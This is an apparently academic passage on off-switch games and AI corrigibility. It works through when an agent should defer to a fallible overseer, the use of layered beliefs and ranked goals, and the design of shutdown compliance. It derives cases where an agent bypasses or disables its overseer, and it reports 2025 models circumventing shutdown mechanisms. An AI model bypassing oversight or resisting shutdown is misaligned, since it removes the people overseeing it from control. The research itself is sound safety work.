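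The procedure reaches this answer by assuming that the overseer never makes a weakly dominated choice, but the agent has reason to doubt this. An overseer who blocks a good action has usually misjudged it, and deleting that choice from the table doesn't make the mistake less likely.

Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure, which allows only strict deletions after the first round, does not go this far. Once the overseer's mistakes have been deleted, asking still ties with acting if the action is good and with stopping if it is bad. Neither acting nor stopping is strictly dominated, so all three options survive. If the agent is certain the action is good, even a slight chance that the overseer will wrongly block it breaks the tie in favour of acting.

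The result also depends on how we model a mistake. Wängberg and colleagues represent an overseer who errs as a rational player with the opposite payoffs. This describes her behaviour accurately, because with only two moves, choosing wrongly is the same as minimising one's payoff. But for such a player, the sound move is dominated. The first round therefore leaves each kind of overseer with a single move, all four cases remain in the table, and the second round deletes none of the agent's options unless the agent has probabilities for the cases.

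Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that people do not try to minimise their own payoffs. This objection doesn't affect the expected payoffs above, which depend only on how often the overseer errs. It matters much more for iterated admissibility, where the reason for an error determines whether the error is deleted from the table.

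### Putting the doubts in a second layer

A layered belief can rank the overseer's mistakes low without deleting them. Let the agent's primary layer be certain that the action is good and the overseer sound. The second layer gives probability *q* to a bad action with a sound overseer, and 1 − *q* to a good action with an overseer who errs. A third layer covers the remaining case. The payoff lists are

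- (1, 1 − 2*q*, −1) for acting
- (1, 0, −1) for asking
- (0, 0, 0) for stopping.

The agent asks only if *q* is more than 1/2, so it still has to judge whether its own error is more likely than the overseer's. If a bad action does 9 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for *q* falls to 1/10, so the size of the harm counts within the second layer. But if the designer puts the overseer's wrong block in a separate layer ahead of the bad action, the agent acts however great the harm. Putting two layers in the wrong order can therefore be worse than misjudging a probability.

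Asking usually takes time or money. If this lowers the payoff by *c*, the list for asking starts with 1 − *c* and the list for acting still starts with 1, so the layered agent acts for any positive *c*. With an ordinary probability *p* of a bad action and a sound overseer, asking is worth 1 − *p* − *c*, and the agent asks if *p* exceeds *c*. When *c* is 0.01, a 5 per cent chance of a bad action is more than enough for the ordinary agent to ask, but the layered agent still acts, however large the harm in its second layer.

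Benavoli and colleagues prove the related result that an agent with no uncertainty never asks its overseer when messages are costly, even if the overseer is perfectly rational. They conclude that an overseer who values her role should not penalise messages to the agent. Any reduction in the cost makes asking more attractive to an ordinary uncertain agent, but has no effect on a layered agent of this kind until the cost reaches zero.

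Expected mistakes lower the value of asking, just as a penalty for asking would. Suppose the agent's primary layer assigns probability 1 to the action being good and a 10 per cent error rate to the overseer. In that layer, acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent bypasses the overseer because it realistically expects some mistakes.

It also cannot learn from her. Suppose she reviews the same action several times and blocks it every time, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error in each review. An agent that starts with a 1 per cent probability that the action is bad revises that probability as follows.

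| Blocks in a row | Ordinary belief that the action is bad | Primary layer of the layered belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 0% |

If the action is good, the probability of three wrong blocks is one in a thousand. Because that probability is positive, the rule for learning from surprising news keeps the primary layer and leaves it just as certain as before, and the same would be true after a hundred blocks.

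If the primary layer instead rules out any mistake by the overseer, a single block has probability zero under that layer, and the agent immediately switches to the second layer. So if the primary layer allows for mistakes, the agent keeps its main theory after any number of blocks, and if it doesn't, the agent abandons the theory after one. Neither is a sensible response to ordinary human feedback, where each block should count as some evidence. A reward hypothesis that the designer takes seriously therefore needs an ordinary probability in the primary layer.

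### How much doubt the agent should have

An ordinary probability can be too high as well as too low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds an agent for customers with varying preferences, where the agent receives noisy evidence of what its own customer wants. Making the agent more uncertain than this evidence warrants gives it a stronger reason to ask, but lowers the average value it produces. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions available, because an agent that knows too little about the payoffs will often propose the wrong action.

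Suppose the action is bad with probability *p* = 0.05 and the overseer errs with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 and asking 0.85, so an agent built to believe that *p* is 0.5 asks and loses 0.05. If *p* is actually 0.3 but the agent is built to believe that it is 0.01, the agent acts, which has an expected value of 0.4, when asking would have been worth 0.6. Both agents make an error, but in this example the overconfident one loses four times as much as the one with excessive doubt.

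Even a correctly uncertain agent may soon stop asking. If *p* is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the agent asks. If the overseer allows the action, the probability that it is bad falls to

(0.3 · 0.1) / (0.3 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.9) = 0.03/0.66,

or about 4.5 per cent. This is below the overseer's error rate, so next time the agent takes the same action without asking. That is the right decision if both starting figures were right. But a designer who wants the agent to remain under supervision whatever it learns cannot get this from uncertainty alone.

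Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of information about *u*. If the agent could get that information in some other way, it might have a reason to disable its switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which the agent learns the overseer's preferences from her choices between pairs of options. The agent recommends an option to replace the one she would otherwise have used, and decides whether to carry it out, leave things as they are, or ask. Benavoli and colleagues assume at first that random noise causes the overseer's mistakes.

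| | Agent certain of her payoffs | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She always chooses correctly | Asking ties with the better alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is never optimal | Asking is optimal if the information outweighs her errors |

In 1,000 simulations, agents learned from 30 noisy choices each. Agents that used a single best estimate of the payoffs never asked their overseer. Agents that represented their uncertainty did ask in some cases, and approximate ways of calculating that uncertainty gave fairly similar results to more exact ones. A designer therefore doesn't need perfect Bayesian calculations to get some deference. However, the simulated choices came from the same kind of model that the agents used to interpret them, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent misunderstands why its overseer makes mistakes.

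### Apparent mistakes and false beliefs

A person can seem to err only because the question leaves out the right answer. Suppose an employee who handles refunds cares about both cost and fairness to customers. An immediate refund scores 1 on cost and 3 on fairness, while asking the customer to return the product first scores 3 on cost and 1 on fairness. If she has to choose, she prefers the return when she gives cost more than half the weight. If her weights vary a little around one half, her choice will change from day to day, even though she has made no mistake about either option.

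Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a rational overseer to make such choices can make her look like one who errs at random. An agent that is certain of her payoffs would then see her as unreliable and stop asking her. They trace this problem to the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models, which requires people to pick one of two answers.

Their remedy is to let the overseer reply that she cannot compare the options, and to represent her preferences with several payoff functions. If she is rational, asking her is then never dominated, whether or not the agent is certain of those functions, but it isn't guaranteed to be best. When the payoff functions disagree, the agent may be unable to rank asking against acting, so it needs a default, like the chooser in Bewley's theory.

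False beliefs are a different problem, because the overseer may know exactly what she wants but be wrong about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes praised the robot when its hand was only in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré describe each course of events by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. If feature *f* is present to degree *a(f)* and the overseer values it at *R(f)*, the true payoff is

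Σ *a(f)* · *R(f)*.

But she can only judge what she believes happened. If she believes that the feature is present to degree *b(f)*, her feedback is

Σ *b(f)* · *R(f)*.

An agent that knows *b* can assign the feedback to the events she had in mind. If she gives a video a score of 10 because she thinks the hand is near the ball and grasping it, the agent learns that the values of "near" and "grasping" add up to 10. Grasping could be worth 10 and being near 0, or the reverse. If she then gives 0 to a second video, in which she can see that the hand is near the ball but empty, the agent can conclude that grasping is worth 10 and being near is worth 0.

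They prove that the agent can always recover the payoffs up to an ambiguity of this kind. The ambiguity disappears when the overseer's beliefs vary enough across all her observations to distinguish every combination of features that could actually occur. More feedback on similar videos would not remove it.

How an agent should respond to fallible overseers depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If each overseer is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. But if all three watch the same misleading video, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the majority is hardly better than one answer. An agent that treated their answers as independent would then be too confident in them.

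The drawback is that a designer rarely knows what overseers believe. Lang and Forré therefore look for models that can represent everything the true belief model could, even if they don't match it exactly. They suggest adapting large AI models for this purpose, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test the suggestion.

### Does the overseer gain by being honest?

How an agent should interpret feedback depends on whether the overseer has a reason to be truthful. In the game of Benavoli and colleagues, honesty is always best for the overseer because the agent uses her message to maximise her payoff. They acknowledge that differing beliefs about the world undermine their guarantees. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, similarly notes that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework behind the off-switch game, implicitly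 assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge. The crossing is worth 1 to the overseer if the bridge holds and −1 if it collapses. She puts the probability of collapse at 0.6, so she expects the crossing to be worth −0.2. The robot puts the probability at 0.1. If she reports her payoffs honestly, the robot values the crossing at 0.8 and goes ahead. It also has a reason not to ask her first, because it expects her to block an action that it thinks is good for her.

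She could stop the robot by claiming that she would lose 20 in a collapse. The robot would then value the crossing at 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. From her point of view, exaggerating is therefore a better reply to this robot than honesty. If the robot expects her to exaggerate, it will discount her report, giving her a reason to exaggerate further. It is not obvious that this process leads to a pair of policies that are best replies to each other.

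How much this matters depends on whose estimate of the risk is better. If the robot has inspected the bridge and she has not, reporting her payoffs honestly serves her well, even though she expects otherwise. If she knows about a crack, she would do better to tell the robot about it than to misreport her payoffs, because a false payoff will also affect the robot's other decisions. The robot therefore needs a way to receive information about the world as well as approval and disapproval.

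*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an agent and an overseer who each see only part of the situation. According to Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the 2024 paper shows that giving the overseer more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to wait for her decision. This happens because waiting itself conveys information.

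### Ranking goals instead of beliefs

In all these cases, the agent asks only because it expects a better result. A designer could instead make deference a goal in its own right and rank it above the task. The agent would then have layered goals, like the investor who first minimised the chance of bankruptcy and then considered wealth. Such an agent can use ordinary probabilities for everything it is unsure of, rather than the layered beliefs of a lexicographic probability system.

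Nayebi ranks five goals for an agent in an off-switch game with partial information:

1. defer to the overseer by waiting for her decision
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid side effects that are hard to reverse
5. do the task.

Each goal has its own score, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of them. Although he calls this combination lexicographic, the weights are finite. They are enough because every score has a limit. The first goal gives 1 for asking and −1 for acting or self-shutdown, a difference of 2α₁ if its weight is α₁. If task payoffs lie between −*B* and *B*, the scores for truth, side effects and the task can together shift the total by at most

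2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅.

So if 2α₁ is larger, they cannot outweigh deference. For example, if *B* = 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, then 2α₁ is 20 and the other four weights sum to 19.

Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round is always to ask, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and then to do the task as well as these goals allow. This holds whatever the overseer's error rate, so the agent asks in all four cases of the earlier table.

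But asking is not always good for the overseer. If the action is bad with probability 0.7 and she errs with probability 0.4, asking is worth 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1. Stopping would be better, but the agent's first goal rules it out. Nayebi shows in general that neither accepting correction nor benefiting people implies the other. To guarantee that the benefit is at least zero on average, he assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average and that the overseer is vigilant. A vigilant overseer always switches the agent off if, given what she knows, she expects the action to be worse than stopping. She may lack information but cannot misjudge what she has, so the guarantee of benefit excludes some mistakes that the guarantee of deference allows.

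He also gives a bound for agents that learn these goals imperfectly. With the weights above, suppose any irreversible effect lowers the fourth score by at least one half. If the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.002 and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.002, the agent will violate one of the four safety goals in at most 3.2 per cent of rounds. The limit on the learned total's error is difficult to meet because it must hold for every possible history. Nayebi's paper on barriers to alignment argues that with many possible situations and limited samples, training will systematically miss some rare, high-loss ones.

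Benavoli and colleagues apply layered goals to shutdown instructions. They require an agent not to prevent a shutdown when the overseer orders one, not to cause a shutdown when she wants the agent to keep running, and to rank tasks independently of these instructions. They prove that an agent can meet all three requirements only if the value it places on shutting down depends on the instruction. An agent with a fixed preference would resist some shutdown orders if it preferred to stay on, or sometimes cause a shutdown if it preferred to shut down.

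A finite bonus for compliance works only if it exceeds any difference in task payoffs, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. If each task is worth up to 3, a bonus of 10 outweighs three tasks but not four. An infinite bonus would give every compliant option the same infinite value, so the agent could not tell a good option from a poor one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option a list with compliance first and task payoff second, and compare the lists in dictionary order. The agent then complies however many tasks are at stake, and uses task payoff to choose among compliant options. Nayebi can use finite weights instead because he limits the task payoff. Which design to use depends on whether the designer can set such a limit in advance.

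Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the ranking that puts the overseer's instruction first. An agent trained on preference data that leave out the instruction would learn to favour whichever of shutdown and continuation was more common. Even data that include it may have too few examples for the agent to learn that the instruction always comes first. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was placed in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's messages.

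A strict ranking becomes hard to use when actions have uncertain effects. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. The same problem could arise with shutdown. If one plan has a 99.9999 per cent chance of obeying a future order to stop and another has a 99.9998 per cent chance, an agent that ranks expected compliance first must choose the safer plan, even if that means abandoning the task. Layered goals make the agent give up any amount of task value for a tiny gain in compliance, whereas layered beliefs made it ignore any harm in a later layer to avoid a tiny loss.

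Benavoli and colleagues argue that "shut down when told" avoids much of this trouble because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its effects. They also assume that the overseer's mistakes affect only her judgements about the task, never the shutdown instruction. That is plausible for a clearly labelled button, but she may press it for a bad reason. The agent will still obey her, so the harm from her mistake depends on what happens after the agent stops. Switching off an aircraft's autopilot is safe if a qualified pilot is ready to take over. Otherwise, the designer has to provide another way to make the aircraft safe.
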